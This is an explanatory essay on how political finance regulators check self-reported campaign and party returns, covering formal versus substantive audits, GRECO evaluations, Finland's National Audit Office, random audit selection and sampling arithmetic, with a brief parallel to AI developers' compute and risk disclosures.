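# Formal and substantive checks on self-reported compliance: political finance regulators and AI disclosures

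## What self-reporting regimes ask regulators to check

Self-reported compliance is a regulated body's own account of whether it kept the rules. Political parties and election candidates give such an account when they file a return of the money they raised and spent. A public oversight body receives the return and checks it in one of two ways. A formal check tests whether the return arrived on time, is signed, has every page filled in and adds up correctly, all of which can be true of a false return. A substantive audit tests whether the return matches the money actually raised and spent, using evidence that the party or candidate does not control.

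Under new disclosure laws, developers of large AI models now file comparable reports on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and on the risks a model may pose. Here too, the developer holds most of the evidence.

Regulators rely on self-reports mainly because they have little choice. A party treasurer knows who gave money, what it bought and which bills are unpaid, while the regulator did not witness the transactions. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which supports election authorities, publishes *Oversight*, a toolkit for political finance regulators by Klein, Jouan-Stonestreet and Ohman. Its chapter *Compliance Control Mechanisms* describes filed returns as the regulator's "primary sources of information".

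Regulators can pay to collect some of the information themselves. Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia have introduced field monitoring, in which observers attend rallies and other campaign events and sometimes estimate what each one cost. IFES calls the practice relatively new, and regulators use the estimates to cross-check returns, not replace them. Field monitoring seems hard to extend to every local contest, since India alone had 283,350 local government bodies by late 2021.

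### What a return contains

*Guidelines on Political Finance* (Jouan-Stonestreet, 2025), a handbook for the Council of Europe's 46 member states, gives a model return. Each donation has its own row, with the donor's name, address and identity number, the method of payment and the date. Loan entries must give the lender, interest rate and repayment period. Spending goes into categories, from rent and salaries to billboards and social media advertising, and a summary page gives the opening balance, total income, total spending, debts and closing balance. The supporting documents are bank statements, contracts, invoices, evidence for the value of gifts in kind, and specimens of campaign material. The candidate and the financial agent both sign a statement that the data are true and that they know the legal consequences of an incomplete or false statement. This commits them to one account of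 the finances, which is a large part of what a regulator gains from a self-report.

Reporting forms vary in their details. The UK's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires a party treasurer to list all campaign payments, disputed claims and certain unpaid ones, and to enclose the invoices or receipts. For candidates in English local elections, Hart District Council's *Return of Candidate Spending* (2026) has five worksheets: payments made, notional spending, other authorised spending, invoices not received, and payments not made. The worksheet for invoices not received matters because a bill that has not arrived does not appear in bank records, so the regulator must learn of it from the candidate or ask the supplier.

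Notional spending is the value of what a campaign receives free or at a discount. Under section 73 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, when a party receives goods or services free, or at a discount of more than 10%, the difference between the market rate and what it paid counts as campaign spending. Without such a rule, a wealthy supporter could lend a party an office and a fleet of vans, and the spending limit would have little effect.

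Notional spending entries have the weakest documentation. South Staffordshire Council (2023) tells candidates to enclose an invoice or receipt for every item above £20, except notional spending. The exception is reasonable because gifts don't come with invoices, but it means the reported figure depends largely on the campaign's own estimate. Jouan-Stonestreet reports that Albania's election commission accepts estimates based on an official price index, the supplier's standard rate, or the average of three comparable quotations.

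Whether something is missing from a return depends on what the rules require. EU countries' thresholds for reporting donations range from €125 in Belgium to €2,700 in Denmark, while 16 of the 27 require the donor's identity for every donation. Reporting periods also differ. France's begins six months before most elections, but where the period covers only the official campaign, early spending often goes unreported. Latvia once required parties to submit spending summaries before the vote, and according to Jouan-Stonestreet the parties responded by moving spending outside the reporting period. A return can therefore be true and complete under the rules and still mislead, a problem that only a change in the rules can fix, not an audit.

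### The European standard and the bodies that apply it

The common European standard is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2003)4* (2003). Four of its articles cover the route from a party's ledger to its regulator:

- **Article 11:** parties, and entities connected with them, keep proper books and accounts, and the party's accounts take in those of the connected entities.
- **Article 12:** the accounts specify every donation, with its nature and value, and identify donors above a certain value.
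- **Article 13:** parties present their accounts at least once a year to an independent authority, and publish them or at least a summary.
- **Article 14:** states provide independent monitoring of party and campaign funding, including supervision of party accounts and campaign expenses.

Article 8 extends the funding rules to candidates' campaigns. Article 2 defines a donation broadly, as any deliberate act to bestow an advantage, "economic or otherwise", which clearly covers an office let at a below-market rent.

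Article 14 is two sentences long and does not define supervision. A country could argue that it had met the wording if its officials simply stamped each return, checked the signature and published it. That would be a poor reading of rules whose stated purpose is to fight corruption, but the text does not rule it out. The recommendation is also not binding. It calls on governments to adopt rules "inspired by" its articles unless they already have effective alternatives. The Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, GRECO, monitors what governments do and publishes its assessments of national oversight.

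The authority that receives the returns differs by country. Jouan-Stonestreet reproduces figures from a database kept by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy. Electoral commissions receive the returns in 44% of countries worldwide and 30% of Council of Europe countries. In the Council of Europe, audit offices (24%), specialised agencies (17%) and anti-corruption agencies (15%) are all more common than elsewhere. Ministries and courts each receive returns in 13% of Council of Europe countries, and parliamentary committees or units in 9%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some countries, including Armenia and Ukraine, split the work between institutions.

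### Four questions

Whatever the institution, its staff can put four questions to a return. They run from easy to hard:

1. Did the report arrive complete and on time?
2. Does it add up?
3. Do its entries match outside records?
4. Is anything missing?

The first two make up the formal check. IFES calls this stage preliminary control and confines it to "no other data than the reports themselves". A clerk can check from the file whether the return arrived by the deadline, on the right template, with the right signature and the required attachments. Failures here are easy to prove and punish, and the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) runs a separate programme of fines for reports that are filed late or never filed. Checking the figures takes slightly more work. The itemised lines should equal the totals, the account should balance or show a surplus, gifts in kind should appear at the same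 value under income and spending, and declared spending should fall within the limit.

To test whether entries are accurate, the substantive audit begins by matching them to outside records, which are held by someone other than the reporting body, such as a bank, a supplier or a donor. For income, IFES recommends tracing each donation to a single transaction on the bank statement, then checking donors against the electoral roll (to find foreigners and minors) and against tax records (to find people who gave more than they could plausibly afford). For spending, the auditor checks whether the quantities on an invoice are real and whether the price looks reasonable.

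Supporting documents are only partly independent of the campaign. A supplier writes an invoice, but the campaign decides which invoices to enclose and could alter a copy before sending it. Comparing an entry with an enclosed copy therefore mostly shows that the campaign's file is internally consistent. The same invoice is much better evidence when the regulator gets it directly from the supplier.

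To test whether a return is complete, an auditor has to work in the opposite direction, starting from evidence outside the return and checking whether the return includes it. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), says that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must select "from a source in which the omitted items are included". A larger sample of the recorded entries does not help. To find unrecorded purchases, for instance, the auditor can start from later cash payments, and to find unrecorded sales, from shipping documents. The hard part is guessing where an omitted item would have left a trace, and a search that finds nothing does not fully prove that nothing was omitted.

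### An invented return

Suppose Dana Holt runs for mayor in a country with a spending limit of €20,000. Candidates must file within 30 days of the vote, enter gifts in kind at market value and declare unpaid bills. Holt files this:

| Line | Entry | Amount (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donations from 38 named individuals | 9,400 |
| 2 | Transfer from the party | 4,000 |
| 3 | Candidate's own money | 1,500 |
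| 4 | Bank loan | 1,000 |
| 5 | Gift in kind: office for two months | 600 |
| | **Total income** | **16,500** |
| 6 | Leaflets | 5,200 |
| 7 | Online advertising | 3,900 |
| 8 | Hall hire | 2,700 |
| 9 | Postage | 2,650 |
| 10 | Office for two months (in kind) | 600 |
| | **Total spending** | **15,050** |
| | Unpaid bills | None |
| | **Closing balance** | **1,450** |

The return arrives on day 28 with both signatures. Holt has enclosed the bank statement, the loan contract, invoices for lines 6 to 9 and a note in which the owner of the office puts its value at €600. The totals are right, the account shows a surplus, the gift has the same value on both sides, and spending is almost €5,000 under the limit. The document has no errors, so it passes the formal check.

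The office, however, was worth far more than €600. An auditor who asks three letting agents about similar premises gets quotes of €1,400, €1,500 and €1,600 a month. At the average of €1,500, the campaign should have reported €3,000 for the two months, so line 10 is €2,400 too low. Checking the entry against outside records catches this error, but checking it against the owner's note would not, because the owner is a supporter who may have named whatever figure the campaign wanted.

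The campaign also had billboards, which a building firm ordered with Holt's agreement. The firm paid the billboard company €4,500 directly. The return doesn't list the billboards or name the firm as a donor. An auditor could trace all ten lines to their sources and correct the office entry without finding the billboards. The campaign's bank statement wouldn't show the payment either, because the money never went through the account. Only the search for missing items can find the billboards, and only if it starts from a source that shows them, such as a field monitor's photographs or the billboard company's order book.

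With both corrections, Holt's spending comes to €21,950, well over the limit. Either correction alone leaves her under it, at €17,450 with the office revalued or €19,550 with the billboards added. An auditor who checked only the entries would report a valuation error but conclude that Holt had kept to the limit.

### "Review" and "audit"

Official documents do not use these words consistently. *Audits*, another chapter of IFES's toolkit, distinguishes a "review" from an "audit", and often treats the audit as narrower. A review is a thorough check of a return's substance. An audit examines financial records against accounting standards, and the law often gives audit institutions no power to go through the whole return. In Montenegro, the Agency for Prevention of Corruption reviews returns for compliance with the political finance law, while the State Audit Institution, which has a narrower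 remit, audits publicly funded entities under the laws on accounting and audit. Jouan-Stonestreet goes further and describes the main purpose of an audit as checking that the declared numbers "add up", a check that Holt's return would pass.

Accountants, by contrast, rank a review below an audit. The International Federation of Accountants' *Guide to Review Engagements* describes a review as offering only "limited assurance" and as suitable for small companies that do not need an audit.

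American practice is closer to the accountants'. According to the FEC's *Compliance offices*, analysts in one division review the reports first, and a separate Audit Division does the audits. The FEC's *Reports Analysis Division Review and Referral Procedures for the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* describes a normal review as "in-depth and comprehensive", but the check is largely formal, though careful. The analysts mostly look at signatures, deadlines, arithmetic, cash balances and whether the right schedules are attached, along with donations that appear to break the limits. "The commission reviewed every return" can therefore describe anything from a date stamp to a search of suppliers' books, so the reader has to find out which records the staff opened besides the return.

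## How to tell a formal check from a substantive one

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's recommendation does not specify how thorough the monitoring of party and campaign money must be. From 2007 the Council's anti-corruption group, GRECO, visited its member states to find out what their oversight bodies did with the returns they received. Its evaluations are the fullest comparative evidence on the subject.

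### How GRECO evaluated a country

GRECO's *Evaluation Report on Greece on Transparency of party funding* (2010) describes a typical evaluation. The Greek authorities first answered a questionnaire and sent copies of the relevant laws. In December 2009 three outside experts (an adviser at Serbia's finance ministry, a Swedish appeal judge and a retired German professor) spent three days in Greece with two of GRECO's staff. They interviewed officials from three ministries, parliament and the courts, and met five political parties, accountants, academics, journalists and the campaign group Transparency International. Their report describes and criticises the Greek system and ends with recommendations, which GRECO's plenary meeting adopted in June 2010. About 18 months after an evaluation, GRECO issues a compliance report assessing what the country has done.

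A government's answers to a questionnaire are themselves a self-report, so the interviews with journalists and accountants were an important way for the experts to compare the law with what officials actually did. But the experts did not trace the entries in a sample of returns to banks and suppliers. GRECO's findings can therefore show that an authority never looked at an invoice, but not how many of the returns it accepted were false. The type of check doesn't settle that question, since parties may have been honest under a purely formal check or dishonest under a strong regulator.

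### What the evaluators found

Doublet's *Political Funding* summarizes the results for the 39 countries that GRECO had examined by November 2011. Doublet was a senior official at the French National Assembly and advised GRECO as a technical expert. Almost all of the countries had some external control, but it often did not go beyond the information that parties and candidates had supplied. Doublet lists 19 countries with this weakness.

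In the plainest case of a formal check, a committee of the Czech Republic's lower house of parliament checked that parties' financial reports were complete, on time and in the required format. The committee could report any irregularities it came across to the tax authorities, but GRECO did not accept this as proper supervision. Slovenia's court of auditors also checked only that annual reports were complete and on time. In Azerbaijan, the only control on annual party accounts was a tax check, and most parties submitted a blank form because they had no taxable income to declare.

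Elsewhere officials did look at the money, but only what parties had declared. Armenia's electoral authorities followed payments through the official campaign accounts but could not assess whether undeclared funds had also paid for a campaign. Croatia's state audit office and Turkey's Constitutional Court did not check for undeclared funds either, so all three would have missed Dana Holt's undeclared billboards.

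Bulgarian auditors accepted gaps of up to 70% between a party's statement and the actual situation. Holt declared €15,050 and spent €21,950. The difference is 46% of the declared figure, or 31% of the true one, so her return would pass a 70% tolerance on either basis, even though she broke the spending limit. The Bulgarian auditors presumably had some idea of the true figures, since they could not have described a gap without one. They had done part of a substantive audit, but the tolerance they set made the result nearly worthless.

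The reasons for stopping at the formal check also differed. Norway's two monitoring bodies had no legal authority to check whether a party's report was accurate, and the country relied on the media and party members to notice breaches. GRECO considered this incompatible with Article 14, so it reads the article as requiring more than receipt and publication. Spain's Court of Audit could ask parties for further explanations when it doubted a report, but it rarely looked beyond what they had provided. Montenegro's finance ministry did little with the reports, either because it thought this was not its job or because it lacked the resources.

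An independent regulator can still lack the powers it needs for substantive checks, as in France. GRECO was satisfied that the French national commission for campaign accounts and political funding was independent. But the commission relied heavily on private auditors, had no authority to verify supporting documents, and could not demand certain documents or carry out on-site checks. According to Doublet, it could detect only the most flagrant breaches.

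Doublet found effective bodies with significant powers of investigation to be much rarer, and gave one example, Ireland's Standards Commission. It could open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint, and refer a case to the police or the public prosecutor. But the law set no penalty for ignoring its requests for documents. Doublet's favourable verdict is also based on the Commission's powers, and a count of the false returns it had uncovered would be better evidence.

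All these verdicts cover the years from about 2007 to 2011 and should not be read as descriptions of the same countries today. Doublet warned that some national rules might already have changed.

### Finland since 2007

Doublet reports that GRECO called Finland's system of control "purely formalistic". The Council of Europe's December 2007 evaluation of Finland explains why. The Ministry of Justice was the main supervisor, but no rule required the accounts to show accurately what a party had raised and spent. Officials examined the books using only what the party told them, with no spot checks of receipts or invoices. They could verify how a party used its state subsidy but not what it received in donations or membership fees. The ministry and the municipal election boards seemed to do little more than store candidates' returns. A candidate who filed a false return, or none, faced no legal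 penalty. GRECO recommended thorough verification of campaign accounts and expenses in addition to the formal check.

Undeclared money was then discovered in other ways. The news article *Finland: the scandal of political parties' funding* reports that the press revealed a foundation's secret support for the prime minister's 2006 presidential campaign, and that the bankruptcy of a company called Nova Group exposed its payments to several politicians. Officials who read only the parties' own documents would have had little chance of finding either.

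Finland passed a new Act on candidates' election funding in 2009 and, following GRECO's advice, gave the oversight to its independent National Audit Office. In its compliance report, GRECO expected only that the transfer might change the situation, and it did. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Oversight of election campaign funding in the 2023 parliamentary elections* (2023) describes a check that goes well beyond storing disclosures. All 273 people who had to file (the elected members and their alternates) did so, seven of them a day late. The office asked all of them for campaign bank statements or equivalent information, and all but one sent something. Staff compared this material with the disclosures and asked 188 people further questions, after which 134 supplemented their disclosures. Altogether, 162 people (59%) added to or changed their disclosure after filing it.

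The 59% includes every kind of addition and correction, so it is not a rate of false returns. Still, almost half of the disclosures changed because of questions that nobody would have asked under the old system.

The check is limited because the office may question the candidate but has no right to demand records from anyone else, including donors and suppliers. Even the bank statements come through the candidate. The office calls this an essential restriction on its oversight, and has remarked that a single media company may know more about the size of a candidate's campaign than the office does. After its work on the 2023 election, it reported that it knew of no reason to doubt the accuracy of the disclosures. That conclusion is fair given the bank statements and follow-up questions, but these checks could miss a Finnish equivalent of Holt's billboards.

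Only one person did not send the extra information, and the law gives the office no power to compel an answer. The office could therefore record only that this disclosure was "formally correct". Its diagram of the process has a separate branch for such cases, in which it cannot verify accuracy or completeness. Most regulators are less open about which returns got the weaker check.

The National Audit Office of Finland has better access to political parties, which must submit their accounts and other financial documents. Its *Report on the oversight of political party funding 2024* (2025) covers audits of 36 party organisations, including every party in parliament. The office found that parties and their associations had not disclosed all the outside contributions they received, and that they filed many late disclosures during the audits. Disclosures filed in 2024 raised the reported total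 for earlier years by about €963,000, compared with the roughly €3.6 million in contributions that parties reported during 2024. Some of the late filings may have been voluntary, although a year earlier the National Audit Office of Finland (2024) had attributed a significant number of such additions to its audits.

These findings concern completeness, and the ministry's old check could not have produced them. The missing contributions were probably found because the parties had recorded them in their ledgers, which an auditor could compare with the public disclosures. A contribution that a party had also kept out of its ledger would be much harder to find.

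Attempts to give the office access to outside records have made little progress. The Parlamentaarinen vaalityöryhmä, a parliamentary working group that sat in 2020 and 2021, proposed a right to obtain information under both the candidate and party funding laws. A reform bill followed, but it lapsed when parliament did not deal with it before the 2023 election.

Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 62/2025 vp* (2025) contains the amendments that Finland's parliament did adopt, in June 2025. Candidates must disclose their campaign loans, with any guarantees and a repayment plan, and name the lender of any large loan that did not come from a credit institution. They must also name the original giver of any large contribution passed on by someone else. Parliament also raised the threshold for naming a donor in parliamentary elections from €1,500 to €2,000. Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan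 mietintö PeVM 3/2025 vp* (2025), the constitutional law committee's report on the bill, justifies the increase by inflation since 2009. The amendments require candidates to report more but do not include a right to obtain records from donors or suppliers, so the office has no new way to test whether candidates have reported everything they must.

### Reforms in other countries

The Czech Republic took the task away from parliament. Since 2017 a separate Office for the Oversight of the Finances of Political Parties and Political Movements has supervised party and campaign money. France kept its commission but strengthened it with a 2017 law on confidence in political life, which lets the commission demand the accounting records and receipts it needs to check a party's accounts. Both reforms address criticisms GRECO made. But they are only changes to the law, and Spain's experience is a reason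 not to assume that an authority uses every power it has.

Greece is a more mixed case. GRECO had found the Greek check largely pro forma, and parliament tightened the law in 2014 and again in 2017. OECD's *Political finance in Greece* judges the resulting legal framework relatively sound but finds that parts of the law remain hard to implement and that the monitoring authority needs more capacity. One of the 2017 changes, however, weakened the evidence. Banks used to have to tell the Audit Committee which accounts a party used, but the new law made the parties report this instead, so a party that wants to hide an account is now responsible for reporting it.

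Progress on paper was widespread. *Political Parties' Annual Accounts and the Impact of the Group of States* (2016) compares the law in 18 European countries and concludes that GRECO had a significant impact on the transparency of party accounts. The study scores five things:

- whether parties must submit accounts;
- whether there is a standard form;
- whether the accounts must be public;
- whether the auditor is independent;
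- whether the monitoring body is independent.

All five are worth having, but none concerns what the monitoring body does with the accounts, so a country could get full marks even if its officials checked only the date and the signature.

### Signs to look for

The cases suggest four signs that a reader can look for in an oversight body's published reports, without seeing any of the returns.

| What to look at | Suggests a formal check | Suggests a substantive audit |
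|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the findings | The return and its enclosures | Records from banks, suppliers, donors or other authorities |
| Unreported items | No finding ever concerns one | Some findings identify money missing from a return |
| Published results | Numbers of returns received, late or unsigned | Audit methods, tolerances, and the number and size of errors |
| Age of the accounts at the verdict | A few days, for hundreds of returns | Long enough for an audit, but soon enough for a penalty |

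A record's strength as evidence depends mainly on how it reached the authority. A bank statement, like an invoice, is stronger when it comes straight from the issuer, since a candidate who hands over a statement may have other accounts. An authority's past findings are also better evidence than the wording of the law of whether its checks are substantive. If an authority has the power to question suppliers, its reports should eventually mention something a supplier told it.

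Whether an authority finds unreported items is probably the best sign of whether its checks are substantive. If it has examined hundreds of returns over several elections and never found a missing donation or payment, it is usually more likely that the authority wasn't looking than that nobody left anything out. The Finnish audit office says that parties follow the funding rules fairly conscientiously, yet its audits still found contributions that they had not disclosed. It is an even worse sign if journalists, creditors or the police keep finding money missing from returns that the authority has accepted.

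An outsider cannot know about a tolerance like Bulgaria's unless the authority publishes its methods. It should say what it compared with what, how large a difference it ignored and how many returns it had to correct. A low correction rate may only mean that the authority checked little, so a country that reports 2% does not necessarily have more accurate returns than Finland, which reports 59%. Confidentiality is a poor reason to publish nothing. Finnish law keeps candidates' bank statements secret, but the office still reports how many it asked for, how many it received and how many disclosures changed. In Greece, at the time of GRECO's visit, neither the auditors' reports nor the minutes of the Control Committee were published, so an outsider could not have judged the work.

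An authority that approves hundreds of returns within days of receiving them has probably had time only for a formal check. A thorough audit takes time, so a long delay doesn't show that the check was formal, but it may have made the check useless. Spain's Court of Audit published its report on the 2005 accounts in 2008. Finland's audit office published its report exactly six months after the filing deadline for the 2023 election. Even six months would have been too slow in some of the countries GRECO visited. Doublet found that administrative penalties had to be imposed within two months of the offence in Armenia and Georgia, and within three months in Bulgaria and Moldova, so an auditor there could prove that a return was false after the deadline for fining anyone had passed.

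## Screening every report and choosing which to audit

An oversight body that receives hundreds of returns rarely has enough staff to investigate them all before the deadline for imposing penalties. It can, however, screen every return for problems visible in the document itself, then choose some for a substantive audit.

### Screening

Screening begins with the design of the form. If every party fills in the same template, a clerk can compare returns and quickly notice a missing section. IFES's *Oversight Institution's Role(s)* suggests locking the cells of a spreadsheet template so that filers cannot change its layout. Where returns arrive on paper, it suggests that two people each enter the figures, using software that rejects any mismatch. Double entry is slow, but it gives auditors data they can search and compare with other records.

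Electronic filing removes the need to retype reports and checks the data as the party enters it. Latvian parties enter their finances in a database run by KNAB, the country's anti-corruption bureau. The *Regulations Regarding the Submission and Publishing of the Information of Political Organisations*, published on Likumi.lv, require a party to report each donation within 15 days, giving the amount, the date and the donor's name and identity number. After an election, the system generates the form for the party's campaign accounts, which an authorised person must complete and sign electronically within 30 days. The system then publishes the donations and accounts automatically.

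Jouan-Stonestreet reports that the Latvian system runs automatic "feasibility checks" and dates the system to 2017. But KNAB (2020) announced only in March 2020 that work on implementing it had started, so the full version is probably newer. Such software can reject a donation with no identity number or a total that doesn't match its lines. It would still have accepted Dana Holt's €600 office entry, because €600 is a valid number.

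Validation also hides evidence of careless bookkeeping. A paper return full of mistakes is a sign that the campaign's books may be poor. Once software forces every filer to fix such mistakes before submitting, careful and careless campaigns produce equally tidy returns. A regulator can keep some of this information by storing the rejected attempts.

When screening finds a gap, officials usually write to the filer to ask for a correction. US lobbyists must report their work and their political contributions, and officials of Congress notify them in writing if they break the filing rules. If they don't respond adequately within 60 days, the officials refer them to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 12,391 such referrals for missing reports from 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, the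 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of these cases. Getting a report filed can take years, though not every unresolved case involves a lobbyist refusing to comply, since many concern people who no longer work for the firm in question.

IFES points out that a regulator can publish returns before reviewing them, because the filer remains responsible for errors and omissions. In Finland, parties upload their data to a database that the public can read directly. A searchable database lets readers look for one donor across several parties and years, which is hardly practical with scans. Transparency International Ukraine contrasts the country's newer electronic register with the scanned party reports that Ukrainians once had to read.

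### The case for formal checks

Formal checks were useful even in the countries that GRECO criticised for doing nothing more. They take little enough work that a regulator can apply them to every filer, and since every filer faces the same test, a party can't easily complain that the regulator singled it out. They also secure a signed statement that someone can later prove false. Once Holt has left the billboards out of her return, she can no longer say she meant to declare them.

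Publication also lets people check returns against things the regulator doesn't know. A rival candidate who drove past Holt's billboards every morning can see within a few minutes that Holt's published return omits them. The rival has a strong motive to look, and the regulator spends nothing on the search.

These benefits depend on someone checking the reports and on a penalty for false statements. Journalists and rivals will probably examine a national campaign more closely than a village one, and they can't demand bank records. ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, calls disclosure the most basic method of oversight, but says that the reliability of disclosures depends directly on the effect of audits, including their deterrent effect. That seems right, because a signed statement helps catch a liar only if there is some chance that someone will check it.

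### The UK company register

For a long time Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies, mainly recorded what companies sent it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it a more active role. Since 4 March 2024, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* (2026), it has had new powers to query and reject information and to remove more of what is inaccurate. It can compel a company to answer a formal query. Depending on whether and how the company answers, Companies House may correct the entry, add a public warning, prosecute, or strike the company off the register.

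Companies House has used its new powers widely. Its *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026) reports that the agency has rejected thousands of suspicious filings. Its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) says that the agency addressed problems at about 158,000 companies in the year to March 2026. By the end of that month it had removed 151,000 misused office addresses and 22,900 documents from the register. Directors have had to verify their identities since November 2025, with a transition period for existing directors.

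Most of these figures concern who runs a company and where it is, which matters because fraudsters often register companies at other people's addresses. But a director with a verified identity can still file false accounts. In one case, five companies with no genuine business filed accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. Some of the accounts were forged and named reputable accountants and solicitors as auditors without their knowledge. Companies House referred the companies to the Insolvency Service, whose investigators could not get legitimate accounting records. The High Court then shut the companies down.

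Substantive work of that kind happens on a much smaller scale than the screening. Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals to the Insolvency Service on 231 cases during the year, which led to 19 investigations. The large totals also measure the agency's activity, so they would rise with its effort even if the register became no more accurate. Measuring accuracy would require testing a random sample of filings. The UK's National Audit Office is examining the changes, according to its *Reforms to Companies House*.

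### Choosing which reports to audit

Auditing everyone is the simplest rule, and it works when there are few filers, as in Finland. Regulators with more filers sometimes audit everyone in one group. IFES suggests winning candidates or parties that receive public money, and Slovenia's Court of Audit must audit every party that gets at least €10,000 a year from the state. Automatic checks, such as Lithuania's comparison of donors with state databases, can also cover everyone. IFES's *Case Study on the permissibility of donations* notes that some regulators check whether every donation is legal, others check a sample, and some check none.

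Rotation spreads audits over several years so that every filer is eventually audited. It is fair and easy to plan, but a party that knows it will be audited in 2028 can be careful only for that year. Puerto Rico provides some evidence for this worry. Audit reports published there just before an election reduced municipal corruption for a while, but the effect faded in later rounds of audits. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, contrast this with Brazil, where politicians cannot anticipate audits because the government assigns them by lottery. A regulator could also rotate in a random order and announce each year's names only after the filing deadline.

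Under risk-based selection, regulators audit the reports most likely to contain problems. IFES's examples of warning signs include past violations, complaints, press reports of irregular financing, and donors who win public contracts. Newcomers who don't know the rules are another sensible group to check.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 returns and can audit 50. Its warning signs flag 200 returns, of which 20% are false, while 2.5% of the other 800 are false. If audits always detect false returns, auditing 50 returns drawn at random from all 1,000 would find about three false ones. Auditing 50 flagged returns would find about ten, and auditing 40 flagged returns and ten drawn at random from the unflagged ones would find about eight.

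The random share therefore reduces the regulator's findings by about two, but it is worthwhile. Without it, the 800 unflagged filers face no audit, and a treasurer who works out the warning signs can simply avoid them. The regulator would also never discover the 20 false returns in that group, so it couldn't tell whether its warning signs worked. Past violations are an especially problematic sign because the filers with a record of them are mostly those who have already been audited. A regulator that relied on past violations alone would keep returning to the same parties and take each new finding as proof that it had chosen well.

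A public lottery also has a political advantage. A governing party can dispute a risk score and accuse the regulator of singling out its enemies, but it can hardly make that accusation when a lottery decides which reports are audited.

### A random sample of US lobbying reports

Each year, GAO audits a small random sample of lobbyists' reports. Its latest audit sampled 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports that declared at least $5,000 of income or expenses. Staff interviewed each lobbyist and asked for documents to support the report. From this sample, GAO estimates that for 94% of all such reports, lobbyists could document their income or expenses, and for 80% they could document every individual lobbyist named.

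Those documents came from the lobbyists' own files, so they mostly show that the reports agree with the files. A missing document doesn't prove an error, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep any. The results were worse when GAO staff looked up lobbyists' work histories on company websites and in LegiStorm, a commercial database. GAO estimates that lobbyists may not have properly disclosed earlier government jobs in 22% of reports, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

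GAO also sampled 160 of the 35,735 half-yearly reports on political contributions, 80 that listed contributions and 80 that listed none. Staff compared each report with the Federal Election Commission's contributions database and found omissions in ten reports from the first group and four from the second.

That is 14 out of 160, or almost 9%, yet GAO's estimate for all reports is 7%. The difference comes from weighting. Reports that list no contributions made up half the sample but about 71% of all reports filed:

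- 12.5% of the 10,510 reports with contributions is about 1,314.
- 5% of the 25,225 reports without contributions is about 1,261.
- Together they make about 2,575 reports, or 7.2% of the total.

The margin of error is up to five percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 2% or as high as 12%. The estimate is imprecise, but it covers every report filed, including those nobody would have suspected, and risk-based audits alone can't provide an estimate that does.

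A sample that is good for measuring errors may do little to prevent them. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many reports are sampled, and 160 is enough for a rough estimate. Deterrence depends on each filer's chance of being audited, which here was less than half a percent. All 14 filers amended their reports after GAO contacted them (one only partly), and the US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. GAO's estimates of the share of reports with missing contributions have stayed between 2% and 7% since 2016, with no significant trend. Those figures give no sign that the audits have made lobbyists more careful, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

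### Randomly audited municipalities in Brazil

Brazil's audits were far more intensive, and the selected municipalities could expect consequences. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing the federal money they had spent. Ten to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each place, reading the accounts and checking whether the schools and clinics existed. Their reports went online and to prosecutors, the police and the courts. By February 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

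A municipality's average chance of selection in each lottery was 1.3%. The government held several lotteries in most years, so the chance over a mayor's four-year term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare places having their first audit with places that had been audited before. Because the selection was random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before. An earlier audit also raised the likelihood of legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%. The study uses a model of how mayors behave to attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the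 8%, which comes directly from comparing the two groups.

The 8% reduction, which may sound small for such an expensive programme, captures only the extra effect of having been audited, because both groups already faced the same risk of a future audit. It doesn't measure how much more corruption there would have been with no audits at all. An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring that. In 2009 the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

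Avis and colleagues found no support for the objection that their main result arose because audits simply teach mayors to hide corruption better, though well-hidden corruption is hard to rule out. Their other results fit deterrence better. Corruption also fell by 7.5% in places with local radio and an additional audited neighbour, where the mayor could have heard about the result but had not learned anything from the auditors directly. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* adds that the legal effect was concentrated in municipalities with a judicial district. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, which suggests that the threat of an audit affects deliberate acts more than mistakes.

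These auditors inspected public spending on site, so the percentages do not apply to campaign returns. But random audits probably also deter campaign filers when they hear about the audits and expect prosecutors to use the findings.

### How many entries to check

Once a regulator has chosen a return, its auditor must decide how many entries to test. Suppose a share *p* of the entries is false and the auditor picks entries at random from a long list. The chance that one entry turns out to be true is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* entries in a row are all true is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

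1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that 20 checks will find at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Tripling the number of checks to 60 raises the chance to about 95%.

Finding rarer errors takes far larger samples. If 1% of entries are false, an auditor needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The number of checks needed for that chance is roughly three divided by the share of false entries. On a short list, the chance is higher than this formula implies because the auditor never picks the same entry twice. If a return has 40 entries and two are false, 20 checks will find at least one about 76% of the time.

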